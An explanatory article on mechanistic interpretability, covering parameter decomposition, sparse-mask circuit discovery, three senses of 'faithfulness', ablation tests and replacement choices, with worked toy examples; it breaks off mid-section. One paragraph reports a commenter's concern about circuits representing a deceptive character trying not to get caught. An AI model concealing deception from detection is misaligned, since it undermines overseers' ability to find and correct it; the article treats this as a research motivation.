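# Faithfulness of parameter decomposition and sparse-mask methods in interpreting neural networks

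## What these methods claim about a network

Parameter decomposition and sparse-mask methods are techniques in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network has learned. Both assume that only a small part of a large network is needed for any one input. *Paper Summary*, a short account by the interpretability company Goodfire of its own work, gives the examples that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue. A language model's weights may store both facts, but removing them should not change the model's answer to a prompt that involves neither.

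A sparse-mask method switches off as much of the network as it can while the network still does some task. A parameter decomposition method splits the weights into components and identifies which ones each input needs. Both methods leave a small part of the network, and researchers claim that this part is the computation the network itself performs, which is a much stronger claim than that it can produce the right outputs.

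### Weights, ablation and circuits

A neural network is a chain of simple operations on lists of numbers. Training sets the network's *weights*, or parameters, which then stay fixed and are mostly stored in tables called matrices. The *activations* are numbers that change with each input. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. A typical layer multiplies the incoming activations by a weight matrix, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

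A single two-by-two matrix, with no constant and no nonlinearity, is enough to show most of what matters here:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), the first output is 3·1 + 1·1 = 4 and the second is 1·1 + 3·1 = 4. For the input (1, −1), the outputs are 2 and −2. Suppose the training data contains only these two inputs.

*Ablation* means removing a part, fully or partly, to see whether the output changes. Setting the top-right weight to zero changes the output for input (1, 1) from (4, 4) to (3, 4). Removing any one of the four weights changes the output on both inputs. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts said to carry out a particular behaviour. If the parts are single weights, each either on or off, the whole network is the only circuit that gives exactly the right output for either input.

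But there is a simpler description of this matrix, and finding it takes a different kind of part. Multiply every entry of a column of numbers by every entry of a row, and the resulting table is their *outer product*. A matrix of this form has *rank one*. W is the sum of two of them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

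The row is the direction the piece reads from, and the column is the direction it writes to. The left-hand piece, the sum piece, adds the two inputs and writes twice the total to both outputs. The right-hand piece, the difference piece, subtracts the second input from the first and writes the result to the first output and its negative to the second. On (1, 1) the difference is zero, so removing half or all of the difference piece leaves the output at (4, 4). On (1, −1) the sum is zero, so the sum piece contributes nothing. Each of these inputs now needs only one of the two parts, whereas before it needed all four.

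This is one of infinitely many ways to split W into rank-one pieces. Another is to separate its left and right columns, and if the training inputs had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), that split would have needed the fewest pieces per input. Parameter decomposition therefore has to use both the weights and the data to find its pieces. It assumes that the split in which each input needs the fewest and simplest pieces also matches how the network works.

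### Superposition, and why neurons make awkward parts

The obvious candidates for the parts of a real network are the units its architecture defines: *neurons* (single coordinates of a layer's activations), *attention heads* (the units that move information between positions in a text in a transformer, the standard design for language models) and whole layers. Neurons are problematic as parts because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

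The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by having them share neurons or directions, with small interference between them. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents as a direction among its activations, though a precise definition has proved hard to give. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny ReLU networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

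The interference between features is easy to compute. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so reading out one feature gives about 0.31 when only its neighbour is present at strength 1. Corners further apart interfere negatively, and the ReLU removes that interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses colours to illustrate the case of three features in two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart and interfere only negatively, at −0.5, so the ReLU removes all the interference as long as one feature appears at a time. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have far more room. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and features that are rarely present seldom interfere with each other.

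When a network has more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. Removing such a neuron also removes parts of several unrelated computations, while keeping it leaves irrelevant parts in the circuit. Larger units have the same problem. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that representations also spread over several attention heads, and even over several layers. Even a perfect list of features would not solve the problem, because the connections between them would still have to pass through too few dimensions. A paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, describes the resulting "interference weights", which are connections that look functional but are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does.

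Arora, Wu and colleagues recently found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers between the attention layers) are as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to re-express activations as a few active features. Neurons may therefore be a better place to start than is usually assumed, although the result doesn't show that each neuron has only one function.

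### Two families of method

The first family takes the architecture's units as given, whether weights, neurons, heads, or the edges that connect them. It learns a *mask* over them, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that each scale one unit down or leave it unchanged. In a recent example, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero and then pruned them. Their mask covers individual activations at many places in the model. They trained the mask to keep as few of those activations as possible while the model still did well on a narrow task. They applied the same mask to every prompt and every token (the chunks of text that a language model processes), so the method produces one circuit per task.

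*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* points out that circuit-finding usually establishes a component's role only on the chosen subset of inputs, and that the same component may have another function on other inputs.

The second family learns its units instead of taking them as given. These units are *parameter components*, vectors in the space of all the network's weights that sum to the original weights. Since a vector of that size takes a lot of memory to store, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, build the components out of *subcomponents*, rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix like the sum and difference pieces above. They allow more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent superposition. The matrix that packs five features into two dimensions can have five subcomponents, one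 per feature, even though two would be enough to reproduce it. They also train a small predictor of each subcomponent's *causal importance*, a value from 0 to 1 for how necessary the subcomponent is on a given input. A decomposition therefore describes which subcomponents are needed on each input, whereas a mask over existing units usually describes a whole task.

Masks are much older than parameter decomposition. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky pruned irrelevant units from networks, using gradients to estimate which ones mattered, and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues did something similar for individual weights. By 2021 Csordás and colleagues were training masks to isolate the weights behind a particular function, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues published a circuit from the language model GPT-2 small, which they found by intervening on its activations. Braun and colleagues, who trace this history,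 started the second family in January 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition. A stochastic version followed in June 2025. An adversarial version followed in April 2026, when Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied it to a small but complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. In July 2026 *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reduced the computation needed by decomposing only the mechanisms that handle a chosen subset of the data. Meanwhile, work on masks had produced weight-sparse circuits in November 2025, and by February 2026 there was an open dispute about them.

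### Three claims that share the word "faithful"

Much of the confusion in this literature is about one word. People call a result faithful when they mean any of the following:

- The parts sum to the original weights. This is *parameter faithfulness*.
- The reduced network, with the supposedly unused parts gone, gives the same output as the full one. This is *behavioural faithfulness*.
- The parts named as used on an input are those the network's own computation depends on. This is *mechanistic faithfulness*.

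Braun and colleagues used plain "faithfulness" for the first sense and added a footnote to distinguish it from the second, which was the established meaning in work on circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues later gave the first and third senses separate names. A mask over existing weights always satisfies parameter faithfulness, because the kept and discarded weights add up to the original, so the term is uninformative for mask methods. Parameter faithfulness does constrain a decomposition, but less than the name suggests.

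To see how weak, go back to W and its two training inputs, and build a decomposition that is nonsense. For the input (1, 1), invent a piece P that multiplies the first input by 4, writes the result to both outputs, and ignores the second input. For (1, −1), invent a piece Q that writes 2 times the first input to the first output and −2 times it to the second, and also ignores the second input. Then let a filler piece F be whatever is left over:

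$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}}_{P}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}}_{Q}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}}_{F}$$

Declare that (1, 1) uses only P, that (1, −1) uses only Q, and that nothing ever uses F. Each piece contributes the following:

| Piece | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
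| Q | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| F | (−2, 2) | (−4, −4) |
| All three (= W) | (4, 4) | (2, −2) |

The pieces sum to W exactly. P alone gives the right output on (1, 1), and Q alone gives the right output on (1, −1). The result is perfect by the first two standards and as sparse as the faithful split into sum and difference. But choosing P and Q required only a list of W's outputs, with no look at W itself. W combines both inputs, while P and Q never use the second one.

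The table also shows where the trick hides. On (1, 1), the supposedly unused Q contributes (2, −2) and the supposedly unused F contributes (−2, 2). They cancel, so removing both together goes unnoticed, while removing F alone changes the output to (6, 2). In the honest split, the unused piece contributes zero and can stay, go, or stay by half. (Checks on partial and selective removal, which the next section defines, exploit exactly this difference.)

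The same construction works at any scale. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the general version, which they call a giant lookup table, with one made-up component for every training example and a filler for the remainder. Braun and colleagues earlier described a variant that uses a set of expert networks unrelated to the target. Both are thought experiments, and training may well never produce anything so extreme, but milder versions do seem to arise. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied transcoders, which are sparse substitute networks trained to imitate the input-output behaviour of a network's layers. In a toy model computing Boolean functions, where the true circuit was known, the transcoders could match the model's behaviour but misrepresent its circuit, turning a computation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts.

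### What goes wrong with an unfaithful account

Behavioural faithfulness is enough for someone who only wants a smaller network for a narrow task, but changing the model or predicting what it will do next requires more.

A wrong decomposition can mislead someone who edits a network. Suppose a researcher wants W to stop responding to (1, 1), and trusts the nonsense decomposition, in which only (1, 1) uses P. After P is deleted, (1, 1) gives (0, 0) as intended, but the answer on (1, −1) also changes, from (2, −2) to (−2, −6). Deleting the sum piece instead also makes (1, 1) give (0, 0), and it doesn't change the answer on (1, −1). Bushnaq and colleagues tried this kind of edit on their language model. They found a subcomponent that responds to the eyes of emoticons and changed the direction it writes to, after which the model tended to complete emoticons with a shocked "o". They call the example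 cherry-picked, and the edit had side effects, but it is the right sort of experiment, because if a label is wrong about where a part matters, editing that part should cause damage elsewhere.

Prediction fails in a similar way. On the new input (0, 2), W gives (2, 6). The sum and difference pieces predict that exactly, but P and Q together predict (0, 0). Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found a similar failure in language models when he replicated the pruning method of Gao and colleagues. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to complete a sentence that mentions two people, where the right pronoun refers to the first person named. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could score well by looking only at the second name and picking the pronoun for the opposite gender. That shortcut fails when both people have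 the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, but many of the pruned circuits got almost all of them wrong.

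## Deciding when a part counts as unused

The pruned circuits that failed on same-gender sentences were missing parts that the full model needed for those sentences. Any method that leaves parts out needs a way to identify which ones are unused on a given input. One test is to remove a part and see whether the output changes, but the result depends on which other parts are also missing. In the nonsense decomposition of W, removing F alone changed the output on (1, 1), while removing F and Q together did not. A definition of "unused" therefore has to specify which combinations of removals count.

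### Two tests

Suppose a decomposition splits a network's weights θ into parts P₁ to P_C that sum to θ. Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on an input x, and give each part a label s_c(x), which is 1 if the part is used on x and 0 if it is not. The *joint ablation test* removes all the unused parts at once and checks that the output stays the same:

$$f\Big(x;\ \sum_{c} s_c(x)\,P_c\Big)\approx f(x;\theta)$$

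Bushnaq and colleagues complain in the announcement of their 2026 work that some circuit-finding methods look only for the largest set of parts that can be removed without changing the output.

Braun and colleagues thought this too weak. If a part plays no meaningful role in computing the output, they argued, then removing half of it, or removing it while keeping other unused parts, should make no difference either. This is the *any-combination test*. The formula for it comes from the 2025 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues. Each part gets a mask m, and its causal importance g sets the lowest value that the mask may take:

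$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,\qquad f\Big(x;\ \sum_c m_c P_c\Big)\approx f(x;\theta)\quad\text{for every } r\in[0,1]^C$$

When g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, so the part stays fully on. When g is 0, the mask equals r and can be anything from 0 to 1. When g is 0.4, the mask runs from 0.4 (at r = 0) through 0.7 (at r = 0.5) to 1. If every g is 0 or 1, the joint test is the single case where every r is 0.

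For a language model, "≈" usually means a small KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution over outputs differs from another (zero means identical). For smaller networks it usually means a small mean squared error. Researchers have to choose how small, so "unused" is always relative to a tolerance. In a language model, each position in a text has its own importance values and masks, so a part can be unused at one word and used at the next. Strictly, the test then covers every combination of masks across positions.

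With n unused parts, there are 2ⁿ ways to switch them on or off, before counting partial settings. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026 has about 10,000 live subcomponents, and on average only 205 of them count as used at a given position. The number of on-off patterns for the rest has more than 2,900 digits. Nobody can test them all, so the decomposition methods approximate the full test with gradients, random masks, or masks chosen to damage the model's output.

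Labeling every part as used also passes both tests trivially, because it leaves nothing to remove. The tests can only rule out a claim that some parts are unused, so a method needs a separate incentive to label as many parts as possible unused. In practice, this incentive is a penalty on large g values during training.

### Every path from "all on" to "only the used parts on"

Braun and colleagues originally stated the strict condition in terms of paths. Each path starts with every part fully on and ends when only the used parts remain. Along the way, parts can be turned down in any order and at any speed, but never back up. The output must stay the same along every path. In symbols, each part c follows a non-increasing curve γ_c(x, t), with γ_c(x, 0) = 1 and γ_c(x, 1) = s_c(x).

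The requirement about paths and the requirement about masks allow exactly the same masks. Along any path, a used part starts and ends at 1 and can't rise after falling, so it stays at 1. An unused part starts at 1, ends at 0 and stays in between. So the formula permits every mask on the path. Conversely, every permitted mask lies on an allowed path, which runs in a straight line from "all on" to that mask and then in a second straight line to "only the used parts on". This path is allowed because no part rises on either leg. The same argument works with fractional importance values if the paths end at g instead of at 0 or 1.

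The condition has to cover every path. Checking only a single straight line, along which all the unused parts are reduced together, would miss the failure that the strict test is meant to catch.

### Two parts that cancel

On some input, part A might contribute +5 to the output, part B −5, and everything else 2. If a and b are the masks on A and B, the output is 2 + 5a − 5b.

With parts A and B both on, the output is 2. Turning both off leaves it at 2, so the claim that they are unused passes the joint test. But removing only A gives −3, and removing only B gives 7. If a and b are the mask values of A and B, with 1 for on and 0 for off, the squared error is 25(a − b)². The error is zero everywhere on the straight line from "both on" to "both off" because a equals b there.

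Random masks reveal the problem. If a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their difference has mean 0 and variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, so the mean squared error is 25/6, or about 4.2. The worst mask, with one part fully on and the other fully off, gives a squared error of 25, six times the average. How a training method picks its masks matters because of this gap between the average and the worst case.

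A and B must both count as used to pass the strict test. Marking only A as used doesn't help, because the test can still reduce B and leave nothing to cancel A's +5. Giving both the same partial importance g helps very little, because the worst squared error is 25(1 − g)², which is below 0.01 only when g exceeds 0.98.

Two parts, A and B, can count as used even though removing both changes nothing. If they were merged into a single part with one mask, that part would count as unused, because A + B contributes zero on this input at any mask strength. Whether a part counts as unused therefore depends on where the decomposition draws its boundaries, as well as on the network. Bushnaq and colleagues raise this point about their own method, which tests rank-one subcomponents separately and only afterwards groups them into larger components. Two separate masks can take any pair of values, while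 a shared mask allows only equal values, so the test is stricter than the final components require. The researchers don't know whether this causes much trouble in practice.

Merging two parts that cancel does not always fix a decomposition. In the nonsense decomposition of W, Q and F cancel on (1, 1), and their sum, Q + F, is a rank-one piece that contributes nothing there. But on (1, −1) the original decomposition needed Q without F, so the merged one has to use both P and Q + F to get the right answer. The merged decomposition passes the strict any-combination test but uses an average of 1.5 parts per input, while the split into sum and difference needs only one. More than one decomposition can therefore pass the test, and we need the preference for fewer used parts to choose between them.

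### Why removing part of a part matters

So far, switching parts fully on or off in every combination would have been enough to expose the error. Nonlinear layers can hide a cancellation inside a single part. Suppose a part with mask m feeds the value m to two ReLU neurons, and the output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(m)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(m-\tfrac12\right).$$

A part can drive two neurons whose effects on the output cancel exactly when the part is at full strength. In this example, the output is 1 − 1 = 0 with the part fully on and 0 with it fully off, but ½ at half strength, so only partial removal shows that the part has any effect.

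Nonlinearities can also make a part *partly* important. Suppose a part inhibits a neuron, so that the neuron's value is ReLU(1 − 4m), where m is the part's strength from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). The neuron outputs 0 when m is at least 0.25 and fires when m is lower. The part's causal importance is therefore 0.25, the lowest m that gives the same output as leaving the part fully on.

Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly treat importance as a matter of degree in their 2025 paper, but they acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the importance predictor mostly sorts subcomponents into two classes. They suggest that a future version could rank subcomponents by the error one is willing to accept, so that a reader could choose between a short, rough account of a computation and a longer, more accurate one.

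### Combining explanations of single inputs

An explanation of one input is of little use by itself, because people want to know how a model does a task in general, such as closing brackets. A decomposition lists the parts the model uses on one input at a time. The main argument for the strict test is that it lets people combine these lists.

Let S₁ be the set of parts used on input x₁, and S₂ the set used on x₂. Build a network that keeps every part in either set and drops the rest. From the point of view of x₁, everything in S₁ is fully on. Every other part is unused on x₁, so it may take any value, including fully on if it happens to belong to S₂. The combined network is therefore one of the masks that the strict test already covers for x₁, and its output on x₁ must be right. The same reasoning applies to x₂:

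$$f\Big(x_1;\sum_{c\in S_1\cup S_2}P_c\Big)\approx f(x_1;\theta),\qquad f\Big(x_2;\sum_{c\in S_1\cup S_2}P_c\Big)\approx f(x_2;\theta)$$

The same argument works for any number of inputs. Errors do not accumulate as inputs are added, because the test compares every permitted mask directly with the full network. If every permitted mask keeps the error on each input within some bound, then combining the explanations for a thousand inputs keeps the error on each input within the same bound. When importance values are fractional, the combined explanation uses the largest value for each part.

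The joint test does not guarantee this. Let x₁ be the input from the cancellation example, with A and B both labeled unused. On a second input, x₂, let A contribute 5 and everything else contribute nothing, so only A is used. Each explanation passes the joint test. But the combined network keeps A and the rest without B, so on x₁ it gives 7 instead of 2 because B no longer cancels A.

Deletions work the same way. If a decomposition passes the strict test, deleting parts that an input doesn't use leaves the output for that input unchanged. In the nonsense decomposition, deleting P changed the answer on (1, −1), where P was supposedly unused. The strict test would have checked this deletion, because one of its masks turns P off and leaves Q and F on.

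Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build up in this way from single positions in a text to narrow behaviours, such as choosing a pronoun, and eventually to an account of the whole model. But the combined set of parts grows with every input, and it explains very little once it contains most of the network. The guarantee also covers only the inputs on which the test held, so a researcher who tests only opposite-gender sentences learns nothing certain about other sentences, however thoroughly they vary the masks. Bushnaq and colleagues add that no real decomposition passes the test completely, and they can't yet tell how close it must come for explanations to combine. Passing completely may even be the wrong goal, because a worst-case mask can add up the tiny interference from thousands of idle parts.

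### Do different inputs use different parts?

The whole approach assumes that a network leaves some of its weights unused on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this too, reasoning that a network that used all its weights on every input would have no separable parts to find. They describe two ordinary ways for weights to go unused. The incoming activations can be perpendicular to the direction that the weights read from, as (1, 1) is for the difference piece of W, or the weights can feed a ReLU neuron that stays at zero.

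The strict test becomes uninformative where the assumption fails. A part that every input uses always has a mask of 1, so the test never varies it. If a weight matrix has two such parts, weight can be moved from one to the other, and any split with the same total passes equally well. If the training data for W had included inputs pointing in every direction, almost all of them would have needed two rank-one pieces, whichever pieces were chosen, and there would have been no reason to prefer the sum and the difference.

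A commenter on the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues thought this was a serious problem for language models. The commenter guessed that the most important circuits are useful on many tokens, and that transformers don't look very sparse. Their example was circuits that represent a deceptive character trying not to get caught. These might matter on perhaps one token in 10,000 of the original training text, but much more often after further training, if by then they were driving real deception.

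The test doesn't require extreme sparsity, though. Even a part that acts on half of all tokens can have its mask varied on the other half. The objection is strongest for computations that run on nearly every token. The figure of 205 used subcomponents out of about 10,000 doesn't settle the matter, because training penalises every subcomponent that counts as used and would push the number down in any case.

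### Do the parts add up?

Braun and colleagues' second assumption, which they call *parameter linearity*, is that each mechanism is a fixed vector in the space of weights, that the network is the sum of these vectors, and that subtracting the inactive ones doesn't disturb the rest. They tested this by removing random combinations of inactive components from a small network that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. They report that the assumption approximately holds for all the toy networks in their paper. Theoretical constructions that pack many circuits into one network also satisfy it, up to a little noise. Braun and colleagues say that whether it holds for large trained networks is an empirical question.

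If the assumption is false for some network, the strict test should still reject false explanations. Suppose two mechanisms share weights so closely that removing any vector damages both. The only decompositions that pass will then treat the two as one large part, or mark a great many parts as used on every input. Such an explanation would be disappointing but not false, whereas the joint test can still pass one that is sparse and false.

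### Is zero the right "off" value?

Removing a part here means multiplying it by zero, but researchers who intervene on activations often replace a unit's value with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, require that the replacement carry no information about the current input. Both zero and the average meet this requirement, but they can lead to different conclusions about whether a part is unused.

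Suppose a part outputs 10 on every input, and a later layer subtracts 10. Setting the part's output to zero shifts the result by −10, so the part counts as used on every input. Replacing its output with its average changes nothing, so the part counts as unused. Both conclusions are reasonable because the two tests measure different things. The network's arithmetic depends on the part's weights, but they convey nothing about the input.

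For parameter decomposition, zero is the natural choice, because removing a term from a sum is the same as setting it to zero. Braun and colleagues call the all-zero weight vector the "null mechanism" because it does nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues count it as an advantage of working with weights that they need not choose a baseline for activations. They are right, but both 2025 papers still treat constants unevenly, because they leave the biases (the constants that a layer adds) whole and always on. The test therefore covers a constant stored in a weight matrix but not the same constant stored in a bias.

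The intermediate masks in the strict test check that the strength of an unused part makes no difference. They do not imitate the part's absence, because a part at half strength still depends on the input. Li and Janson call any replacement with this dependence a "partial ablation".

### Parts that can stand in for each other

Redundancy is the hardest case for either test. Suppose parts A and B contribute a and b to an output of min(1, a + b), and each contributes 1 when on and 0 when removed. Removing either part alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0.

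A researcher who removes parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The two tests avoid this mistake because turning both parts off disproves the claim that both are unused. The table compares this pair with the earlier cancelling pair and shows the output after joint removal in brackets.

| Parts declared unused | Cancelling pair: joint test | Cancelling pair: any combination | Redundant pair: joint test | Redundant pair: any combination |
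|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | passes (2) | fails | fails (0) | fails |
| A only | fails (−3) | fails | passes (1) | passes |
| B only | fails (7) | fails | passes (1) | passes |
| Neither | passes (2) | passes | passes (1) | passes |

The two tests always agree for the redundant pair. Both parts push the output the same way, so turning all unused parts fully off changes the output as much as any mask can. The strict test can give a different result only when parts push the output in opposite directions, or when a part's effect rises and falls as its mask changes.

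Neither test determines which of A and B to keep. With fractional importance values, any pair with g_A + g_B of at least 1 will pass, including a half each. The choice among these pairs then depends on the penalty on importance, which in the methods of Bushnaq and colleagues is the sum of gᵖ over the parts for some power p. At p = 2, the penalty is 1 for keeping one part whole and 0.5 for keeping half of each, so it favours sharing. At p = 0.4, the penalty for one whole part is still 1, but the penalty for half of each is about 1.5, so it favours a single part. In their 2026 training run, p fell steadily from 2 to 0.4. In this toy case, such a run would begin by favouring half of each part and end by favouring A or B alone, though nothing in the network justifies the choice.

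Bushnaq and colleagues describe an importance of 1 as meaning that removing the part must affect the output, but their formula doesn't enforce this. Suppose either of two parts, A and B, can produce a behaviour alone, and A has importance 1 while B has 0. Every permitted mask leaves A on, so the test passes, yet removing A from the full network does nothing because B still produces the behaviour. The test guarantees only that unused parts are safe to remove. Someone who deletes a used part to stop a behaviour may therefore find that the behaviour continues.

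Real transformers contain pairs of components in which one backs up the other, and the backup is often dormant. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe self-repair, in which the backup takes over when the primary component is removed. This shrinks the primary's measured effect, while the backup looks irrelevant in the intact model. They argue that scoring each unit by removing it alone works when contributions add, but misleads when they don't.

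A small model of self-repair shows how far the trouble goes. Let the primary A contribute a, and let the backup B contribute b·ReLU(1 − a), so that B fills in whatever A fails to supply. The output is

$$a+b(1-a)=1-(1-a)(1-b).$$

Swapping a and b leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Every mask therefore has the same effect with the roles of A and B reversed, even though A does all the computation in the intact network and B does none. The claim that B is used and A is unused passes the any-combination test, as does the correct claim. No test based only on outputs under different masks can distinguish the two claims.

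Telling them apart requires looking at the activations inside the unmasked network. Bushnaq and colleagues record a second number for each subcomponent, its *subcomponent activation*, which measures how strongly the incoming activations align with the direction it reads from. For the backup, this number is zero because the neuron it reads from is inactive while A is working.

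## Learning a sparse mask and scoring the circuit it leaves

The tests for unused parts can check a proposed circuit but not find one, and even a small model has too many subsets of parts to try them all. Two common shortcuts evaluate connections individually. ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) starts with the full model, tries deleting each connection in turn, and makes the deletion permanent if the output barely changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these individual deletions at once. It then keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects.

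Estimates of this kind fail on the redundant pair from the last section, where the output is min(1, a + b). When both parts are on, slightly weakening either one doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero. A method that removes parts with zero gradient would drop both, and the output would fall from 1 to 0.

Mask learning freezes the model's weights and uses gradient descent to train one number per part, for all parts together, balancing output quality against the number of parts left on. The researcher has to make several decisions, each of which can change the circuit: which parts to mask, what replaces a removed part, how to make an on-off choice trainable, how strongly to favor a small circuit, and what threshold separates "on" from "off" at the end.

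### Which parts to mask

In a transformer, each component (an attention head or MLP layer) receives the sum of all earlier components' outputs. Each term in that sum is a connection, or *edge*, and a mask can scale each one separately. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of components. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) counts about 3.9 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code.

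Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, compared masks over different units in GPT-2 small. One of their tasks was indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should choose "Mary" over "John". In their results for this task, a node is an MLP layer or one of the pieces into which they divide an attention head:

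| What the mask covers | Weights kept | Nodes kept | Edges kept | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights | 1.87% | 93.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Edges | 100% | 19.0% | 2.97% | 100% |
| Weights and edges | 1.79% | 17.3% | 2.03% | 100% |

The mask over individual weights removes 98% of them, but a node disappears only if it loses every weight, and the mask can't cut edges. The resulting circuit is therefore tiny if measured by weights, but nearly the whole model if measured by nodes or edges.

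Edge masks show which components exchange information but not what happens inside each one. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, masked whole blocks, attention heads and single neurons at the same time. On IOI they removed 73.6% of the neurons in the first layer of GPT-2's MLPs and 59.9% in the second, whereas the edge masks of Bhaskar's group removed none. Part of that gap arises because an edge mask can't remove single neurons from a component it keeps. Node masks also have the practical advantage of using less memory. They took 6 GB, against 33 GB for edge masks, which require storing every earlier output separately instead of a running total. But a list of surviving nodes doesn't show how they connect, which Haider and colleagues name as a limitation.

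### What takes the place of a removed part

When a mask cuts an edge, the component at the other end still has to read something. The usual replacements are:

- zero;
- the part's average output over many inputs (*mean ablation*);
- its output on another input, drawn at random (*resample ablation*);
- its output on a matched *corrupted* input, such as the same sentence with different names (*interchange* or *counterfactual ablation*);
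- a constant trained to do as little damage as possible, which Li and Janson call *optimal ablation*.

A small example shows how much a score can change. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and its log-odds for "yes" are A + B − 4, where −4 is a fixed bias. Positive log-odds favour "yes". On input 1, A is 2 and B is 4.5, so the log-odds are 2.5. On input 2, A is −2 and B is 3.5, so the log-odds are −2.5. A proposed circuit keeps A and the bias and removes B.

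| Replacement for B | Log-odds on input 1 | Log-odds on input 2 | Same answer as the full model | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its mean, 4 | 2 | −2 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Its value on the other input | 1.5 | −1.5 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Zero | −2 | −6 | 50% | 0.95 |

The circuit is almost perfect when B is replaced with its mean, but no better than chance when B is replaced with zero, because B mostly supplies a constant that the bias cancels. The choice also affects which components the mask keeps. A mask trained with zeros has to keep B to get input 1 right, while a mask trained with means can drop it.

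Li and Janson divide the damage from ablating a component into two kinds. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion bears on whether the component mattered. For the median component on IOI, replacement with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacement with zero, 18% as much as resampling, and 33% as much as replacement with the mean. If they are right, most of the importance that zero ablation assigns to a typical component comes from spoofing.

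Yu and colleagues defend replacing signals with zero because, they argue, other replacements don't really remove anything. They measured the cosine similarity between the signal on an edge before and after replacement, where 1 means the same direction. On IOI it was 0.94 for the mean and 0.996 for interchange. But the matched input used for interchange is supposed to share everything except the names, and this shared content could dominate the similarity even if the information about the names has gone. The high similarity therefore shows that much of the signal survives, but not that the information needed for the answer does.

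The strongest reason for interchange ablation is that it uses replacement values the model actually produces, so, as Bhaskar and colleagues argue, the sums that later components read stay close to normal. The circuit then accounts only for what differs between the two inputs. In the greater-than task, the model should complete a sentence about a war that lasted from 1743 to "17" with a number above 43, and the corrupted prompt has an earlier year. Both prompts call for two digits, so whatever makes the model write digits at all can stay outside the circuit, whereas zero ablation requires the circuit to include it. This may partly explain why the zero-ablation circuit that Yu's group found for IOI kept every MLP layer and more of the early attention heads than ACDC's did.

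Counterfactual ablation also requires someone to write corrupted inputs for each task, and for broad behaviours there may be no good ones. Optimal ablation avoids this by using trained constants as the replacement values. At 1,000 edges on IOI, Li and Janson found circuits whose KL divergence was 32% lower than their best result with counterfactual ablation and 62% lower than with mean ablation. The constants can't carry information about the current input, but they are extra fitted parameters and can supply whatever values suit the task on average. They also depend on the circuit, so they work with mask learning, which can train them along with the mask, but not with ACDC, which would have to retrain them for every deletion it considers.

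### Making an on-off choice trainable

A mask that is either 0 or 1 gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because a tiny change in the underlying number almost never flips it. The usual remedy is to make each mask random and train the odds. In a *Gumbel-sigmoid* gate, each part has a trainable number l, and every forward pass draws fresh noise ε:

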